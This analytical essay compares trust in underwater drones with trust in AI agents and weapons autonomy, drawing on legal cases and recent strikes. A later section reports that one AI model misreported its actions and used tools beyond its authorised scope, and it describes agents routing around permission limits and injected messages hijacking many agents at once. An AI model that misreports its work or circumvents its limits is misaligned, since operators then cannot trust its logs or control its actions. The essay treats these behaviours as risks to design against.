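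This time CENTCOM denied it. Webindia123's *Clearly desperate* (2026) quotes Hawkins as calling the claim "clearly desperate" and saying that the United States had "positive control of all of our operational drone assets". His wording leaves some room for doubt, because a broken drone might not count as operational. It is also hard to see how anyone could have positive control of a submerged AUV that was out of contact, unless the phrase only means that each vehicle had reported when expected.

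Iran's evidence is no more conclusive. Webindia123 reported that the vehicle was later confirmed to be a Kingfish, the US Navy's version of the REMUS 600, but did not say who confirmed it. Stephen N R's *Iran claims US underwater drone seizure* included a picture credited to an IRGC account on X. A photograph can identify the model, but many REMUS 600s exist, so an investigator would want a serial number and a record of where that vehicle had last been. The United States could check a serial number in minutes, but might not announce the result. The second capture therefore remains unverified, unlike the first.

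China's seizure of an American glider in 2016 was much easier to establish. The crew of an American survey ship, USNS Bowditch, was close enough to watch a Chinese boat take it and to protest by radio. According to the Los Angeles Times (2016), the unarmed glider had been collecting scientific data such as water salinity, and China agreed within two days to return it. The governments disagreed about the glider's legal status, but both accepted that China had taken it.

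Witnesses also helped in 2022, when Iranian forces twice seized American surface drones. US Navy forces intervened, and Iran released one drone and returned two others the next day, according to The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz*. A UUV that disappears on a lone mission has no such witnesses, so its owner may not learn of a capture until the captor publishes photographs.

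### The Corfu Channel case

A court can sometimes assign responsibility without a witness or a log. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers, Saumarez and Volage, hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. More than 40 sailors died. Nobody had been seen laying the mines, and Albania denied knowing about them.

Three weeks later, the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's permission and found 22 moored mines. Their condition showed that they had been in the water only a short time, so they could not be left over from the Second World War. Britain took the case to the International Court of Justice, which settles legal disputes between countries.

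Britain suggested that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help. The court found the evidence too weak for such a serious charge, and never established who had laid them. It also refused to assume that Albania knew about the mines merely because they were in its waters.

But Albania's exclusive control of those waters made it hard for Britain to obtain direct proof, so the court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt". Two kinds of evidence persuaded it. Albania had been watching the channel closely and had fired towards British ships there in May. Naval experts whom the court sent to the coast also concluded that lookouts keeping a normal watch would have noticed the minelaying.

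In April 1949 the court ruled by eleven votes to five that Albania had known about the mines and was responsible for the deaths and damage because it had not warned the ships. Albanian lookouts had reported the ships nearly two hours before the first explosion, so there had been time to warn them. The court later set compensation at £843,947, which Albania did not settle until the 1990s.

The judgment is encouraging for victims of an armed UUV because it shows that a country can be responsible even if nobody can identify the person who caused the harm. It also avoids much of Sparrow's problem, since holding a country liable doesn't require finding a guilty programmer or commander. But making a government pay doesn't punish anyone, and may do little to make the next planner more careful.

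The court's reasoning would be harder to apply to mines laid by a UUV. Lookouts who could spot a minelayer near the shore would probably miss a submerged vehicle, so a court couldn't infer that the coastal country knew about the mines. It would be even harder to identify the country that sent the vehicle, a problem that investigators of possible seabed sabotage may also face.

If the sender were known, its government alone would control the mission file and perhaps the log. A victim's lawyers could argue that this control, like Albania's control of its waters, should let them rely on circumstantial evidence. The sender's lawyers could reply that in the same case Britain refused to show the court some of its naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court declined to draw any conclusion against it.

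## What carries over to other AI systems

The missions on which people have trusted UUVs mostly meet six conditions:

1. The task is narrow.
2. The vehicle works in a limited area for a limited time.
3. Few bystanders are nearby.
4. The vehicle can do something safe if it loses contact.
5. Any harm is reversible or confined to the vehicle.
6. People can recover a record of what it did.

Some missions did not meet every condition. Autosub2 had no safe action to take under the Antarctic ice, but its owners lost only the vehicle. A moored mine has a very narrow task and hardly moves, yet mines have killed passengers years after a war. The condition about harm therefore seems to matter most, because people can tolerate weaknesses on the other conditions when a mistake means losing only a machine.

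The table applies the conditions to four systems. One is an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out steps on computers. If a hospital sends the agent into its own network to remove an intruder, the intruder may cut the agent's link to the staff or feed it false data.

| Condition | Survey AUV | Armed XLUUV | Aerial attack drone under jamming | AI agent in a hostile network |
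|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Yes | Not if it must tell enemy ships from neutral ones | Yes, if a pilot has already picked the target | Rarely; the job may take hundreds of different actions |
| Limited area and time | Yes, allowing for navigation drift | Weeks, over thousands of square kilometres | Yes; the battery usually lasts less than an hour | Yes, if something outside the agent enforces the limits |
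| Few bystanders | Usually | Under water, yes; at the surface, often not | Perhaps at the front, but not in a city | No; patients and staff depend on the network |
| Safe action on losing contact | Surface or return | Hold fire | Break off and come down in open ground | Stop, though a half-finished repair may leave a system unusable |
| Harm reversible or confined | Yes | No | No | Partly; backups restore deleted files but can't recall leaked ones |
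| Recoverable record | Usually, if it returns | Perhaps the vehicle's log, but rarely the torpedo's | Rarely, unless the warhead fails to explode | Yes, if the log is on a machine the intruder can't reach |

Both weapons fail the condition about harm, so we can infer little about either from a good survey record. The aerial drone does have far fewer chances to make a mistake than a UUV on a 30-day patrol, because its flight is short. The agent is harder to classify because the harm it can do depends on its action. It is less dangerous than a torpedo when it deletes a file that has a backup, but not when it switches off a system that an intensive-care ward is using.

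### The argument from necessity

Michael Horowitz argued that AI-enabled weapons were necessary because jamming can cut the link to a remotely piloted drone. Operators can do little to avoid losing the link under water because of physics, but radio works well in the air until somebody jams it. An operator who expects jamming there can choose another kind of link.

Many operators in Ukraine use drones that unreel a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. Fibres are also getting longer. Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, reported in November that a Chinese company was selling reels of up to 100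 km in Russia, although this doesn't prove that any drone has flown that far. The reel also adds weight to the drone, and every drone still needs a pilot.

Other drones guide themselves over the last stretch to the target. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) described machine vision as software that stores the image of a target and stays locked on to it, even if the target moves. The pilot flies towards the target by video and selects it on the screen. The software then searches each new frame for the same object and steers towards it, whether or not the link to the pilot still works. In the version The Kyiv Independent described, the pilot still has to choose the target.

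If the pilot selects a truck from a kilometre away and the drone flies at 20 metres per second, it hits 50 seconds after the pilot's decision. This case is much closer to a torpedo with a broken wire than to an armed UUV in the third week of its patrol. The pilot can't call off the attack if a civilian walks up to the truck in those 50 seconds, but the software hasn't had to classify anything as an enemy.

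Sources disagree about how well self-guidance works. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's artificial intelligence committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre had proved far more effective than AI targeting. A soldier in the same article called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with moving vehicles. Their judgement may be out of date. According to Trench Art, AI guidance spread widely among short-range drones in 2025 and reached longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Fibre is least practical on those longer flights, so the argument from necessity is most convincing there.

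#### Drones that choose their own targets

Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, the head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a one-time test in which quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a mode for finding and attacking any target in a set area. Human-piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers there, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). If the account is true, the quadcopters were confined to an area but had hardly any limits on whom they could attack there, so civilian safety depended entirely on no civilians being present.

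On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation of the strike, reports that Ukrainian experts examined the wreckage of that drone and others like it and found cameras and small Nvidia computers, but no antennas. None of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. The experts think an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the drone picks its final target, perhaps a propane tank, from the kinds of object it has learned to recognise.

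The experts had unusually good evidence. Some drones failed to explode and the computer was not encrypted, so they could view the stored terrain images and read the code. But all the experts were on one side of the war, and the Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

If their account is right, people had chosen a petrol station in a city, and the software chose only which part of it to hit. A pilot watching the video might have seen the people there and turned away, or might have hit the same tank. The strike is therefore a better example of people setting a limit that does little to protect civilians than of a machine exceeding its orders, because civilians were inside the area those people had chosen.

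Russia also probably had an alternative. By November its forces were using more Molniyas steered by optical fibre, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026). A drone without an operator may have a longer range, and it frees up a pilot. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes guidance software, told The Kyiv Independent that full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's small attack drones "by a factor of 100". His argument is based on the shortage of pilots, so it would apply even without jamming.

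Ukraine officially says it fields no system that selects and attacks targets without human involvement. Small Wars Journal (2026) added that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with the widespread use of AI guidance that other outlets describe. Permitted and forbidden systems may also be hard to tell apart. The Bumblebee drones that Ukrainian brigades use can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), so a person may be in the loop on one flight and not on the next.

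At sea, contact can also end because an enemy sinks the ship in control. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raised this problem after the US Navy first sent an uncrewed surface vessel out with an aircraft carrier's group in October 2026. Part of the solution is organisational, since a second ship could take over if its crew had the access codes and a working link, much as Australian operators handed Excalibur's mission back to Britain. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, doubted that Ukraine's methods would work as easily across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific, which is too far for a fibre link.

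A country fighting off an invasion can reasonably accept risks that others should not. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents the issue as a balance between survival, autonomy and ethics. The survival argument is weaker when the threat is smaller, so it gives much less support to a navy on routine patrol, and almost none to a company whose software agent could stop and wait until staff arrive in the morning.

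### The Minab school strike

Keeping people in contact with a weapon does not ensure that they choose the right target or explain a mistake. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) put the deaths at 156 civilians, including 120 children. American officials quoted in several media reports confirmed US involvement. The reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

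The AI was part of the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines intelligence and helps commanders select targets. The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average, although planners must have prepared many of those targets before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to check that such targets were legitimate.

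Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, thought a person had made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not the result of an investigation. Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

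A human was probably in the loop at Minab, and neither seawater nor jamming kept anyone from calling off the strike. But a person can approve every target and still have no good way to notice that the information about one of them is old. An operator who approves an attack based on a 128-bit sonar report has a similar problem. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) concluded that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. To do that, they need time and a second source of information, which a faster link does not provide.

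The investigation began in March, but the Pentagon had still not published its findings on 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. The military also delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress called for the investigation's findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described the unreleased review, which reportedly found that old intelligence, reliance on Palantir's system and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm contributed to the strike. A United Nations mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

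Minab involves no obvious responsibility gap, because people with authority chose what to attack. The Pentagon also presumably has far better records than anyone could recover from a sunken UUV. The condition that people can recover a record is therefore too weak. Someone outside the chain of command also has to be able to read it and act on it.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decided. A check afterwards comes too late for the victims, so it can't replace someone deciding carefully beforehand. But Lewis is right that nobody can know whether an AI system reduces mistakes without counting them. The same applies to armed UUVs, whose mistakes would be much harder to count.

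### How general-purpose AI differs from mission software

A survey AUV's orders can state nearly everything it may do, but the hospital might tell its agent only to find the intruder and remove him. To do that, the agent may have to read messages, install programs, change passwords and disconnect machines, in an order that depends on what it finds.

Rehearsal is far less useful for an AI agent with many possible sequences of actions. Under the ethical control proposal, people could rehearse every sequence of a small mission, but an agent that chooses among 20 actions at each of 50 steps has 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, possible sequences. Testers can try only a tiny sample of these, so they have to limit what each action can affect instead of approving each sequence.

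The agent's behaviour also comes from training, not from rules that a programmer can read. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had got worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It would also push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used external tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI calls this second problem "scope authorization". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) also reports that the model went beyond what users had asked without checking back.

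Neither account gives the rate at which this happened, so it is hard to compare with anything in the UUV record. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks alone, but greater ability did not bring greater obedience, so a good record for one version is weak evidence about the next. A UUV's log can be wrong because its navigation has drifted, but the vehicle doesn't misreport what it did. An AI agent that misreports its actions makes its own log unreliable, so its operators need a record that the agent does not write.

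Developers try to prevent such behaviour with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as they intend. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that this training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, an agent that reliably asks permission in an office may not do so in a network under attack. By contrast, a UUV's depth limit works much the same in a harbour and a war zone because it depends on a pressure gauge and a line of code.

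The number of copies matters too. Navies run at most a few hundred UUVs of one type, while thousands of copies of an AI model can run at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously exceeding its permissions on any given day. The company would average one incident a day. If the agents fail independently, the chance of more than ten incidents in one day is about one in 100 million, and a small team could handle incidents as they arise.

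Now suppose that the agents share one flaw, and that something triggers it in all of them at once, again with a chance of 1 in 1,000 per day. The average is still one incident a day, but all 1,000 agents fail together about once every three years. The company would have a 48% chance of seeing no incidents in its first two years, so it could easily conclude that the agents are safe. An attacker could also trigger the flaw deliberately. A message that tricks one agent into following a stranger's instructions will probably trick many others.

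### Can the same limits contain a software agent?

In some ways, people can limit a software agent more precisely than a UUV. An AUV's estimate of its position drifts, whereas a computer can exactly enforce a rule about which files an account may open. The best limit on a survey AUV was to send it without a cutter or anything it could release. The equivalent for the hospital is an account that can read files but not delete them. This is a hard limit that the agent can't weigh against its other preferences, and it doesn't depend on the agent's training.

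Time limits and safe defaults carry over as well. The hospital can issue the agent a password that expires after an hour unless a staff member renews it. If the agent loses contact, its access ends automatically. Backups make many mistakes reversible, and a separate machine can keep the log.

The agent is also easier to test than a UUV, because simulations leave out much of what happens at sea. A hospital can copy much of its real software into a test network, run the agent there and start again after every mistake. It can then run the agent on the real network but let it only propose actions. At 200 proposals a day to disconnect a machine, staff could check 3,000 in 15 days. If the proposals were independent and none were bad, the rate of bad proposals would probably be below 1 in 1,000. A rate just under that would still mean about one wrong disconnection every five days, which might be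 tolerable if staff could reconnect the machine within a minute.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra also supports staged trials. The company's tests found the problem before the public could use the model, and OpenAI cancelled a planned release because of it.

The main objection is that a survey AUV never looks for a way around its limits, such as another way to go deeper once it reaches its maximum depth. An agent that can't open a file may find a password in an old message or ask another program to open the file. Usually this would just be the persistence that makes agents useful. But designers can only block the routes they think of, and a capable agent may find one they missed. GPT-6.1 Astra's use of risky external tools suggests that this concern is realistic.

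Permissions can also be harmless separately and dangerous together. An agent allowed to read patient records and send emails can leak the records, even though the hospital had a good reason for each permission. A device as simple as a clock or a pressure gauge can't detect whether an email is a leak.

A hostile network makes this worse because the intruder may control the limits. With an administrator's account, he could keep the agent's password valid for longer, give the agent new permissions or alter the log. An enemy at sea can deceive a UUV with a decoy, but can't usually reset its clock. The hospital can rely only on limits that it enforces from machines the intruder hasn't reached, and it may not know which machines those are.

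Operators also face pressure to loosen limits that work. An AI agent that stops to ask for approval 50 times a day saves little labour, just as an armed UUV that holds its fire whenever it is out of contact loses much of its military value. Operators of survey AUVs rarely faced this pressure, because they lost little by waiting for the vehicle to return.

The engineering methods therefore carry over better than the confidence based on UUVs' track record. After a suitable trial, the hospital could reasonably let the agent disconnect a laptop without human approval. But neither that trial nor the track record of survey AUVs would justify letting it shut down a server in intensive care.

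### What AI developers permit in weapons

Some AI companies used to avoid weapons work. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, but continued to prohibit customers from using its services to develop or use weapons.

Anthropic and OpenAI reached different results in negotiations with the Pentagon in February 2026. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough for this. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might eventually be needed for national defence. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

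OpenAI agreed that the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes. Its published terms bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every attack, so this restriction may rule out less than it seems to. OpenAI also said its models would run only in data centres, not on the weapons. That limit is much firmer, because a UUV or drone that had lost contact couldn't reach the model.

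*Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the American government has acknowledged using Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, to enable strikes on Iran. "Enable" could mean anything from summarising reports to recommending targets.

A developer may not be able to tell whether a military customer follows its rules. Maven reportedly used Claude at the time of the Minab strike. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

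Company policies also can't control software that runs on the weapon without a company's servers. The Nvidia computers in the Molniya drones cost a few hundred dollars each. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but buyers can get them through resale markets. Anyone can download image-recognition software, train it on pictures of propane tanks, and run it on these computers.
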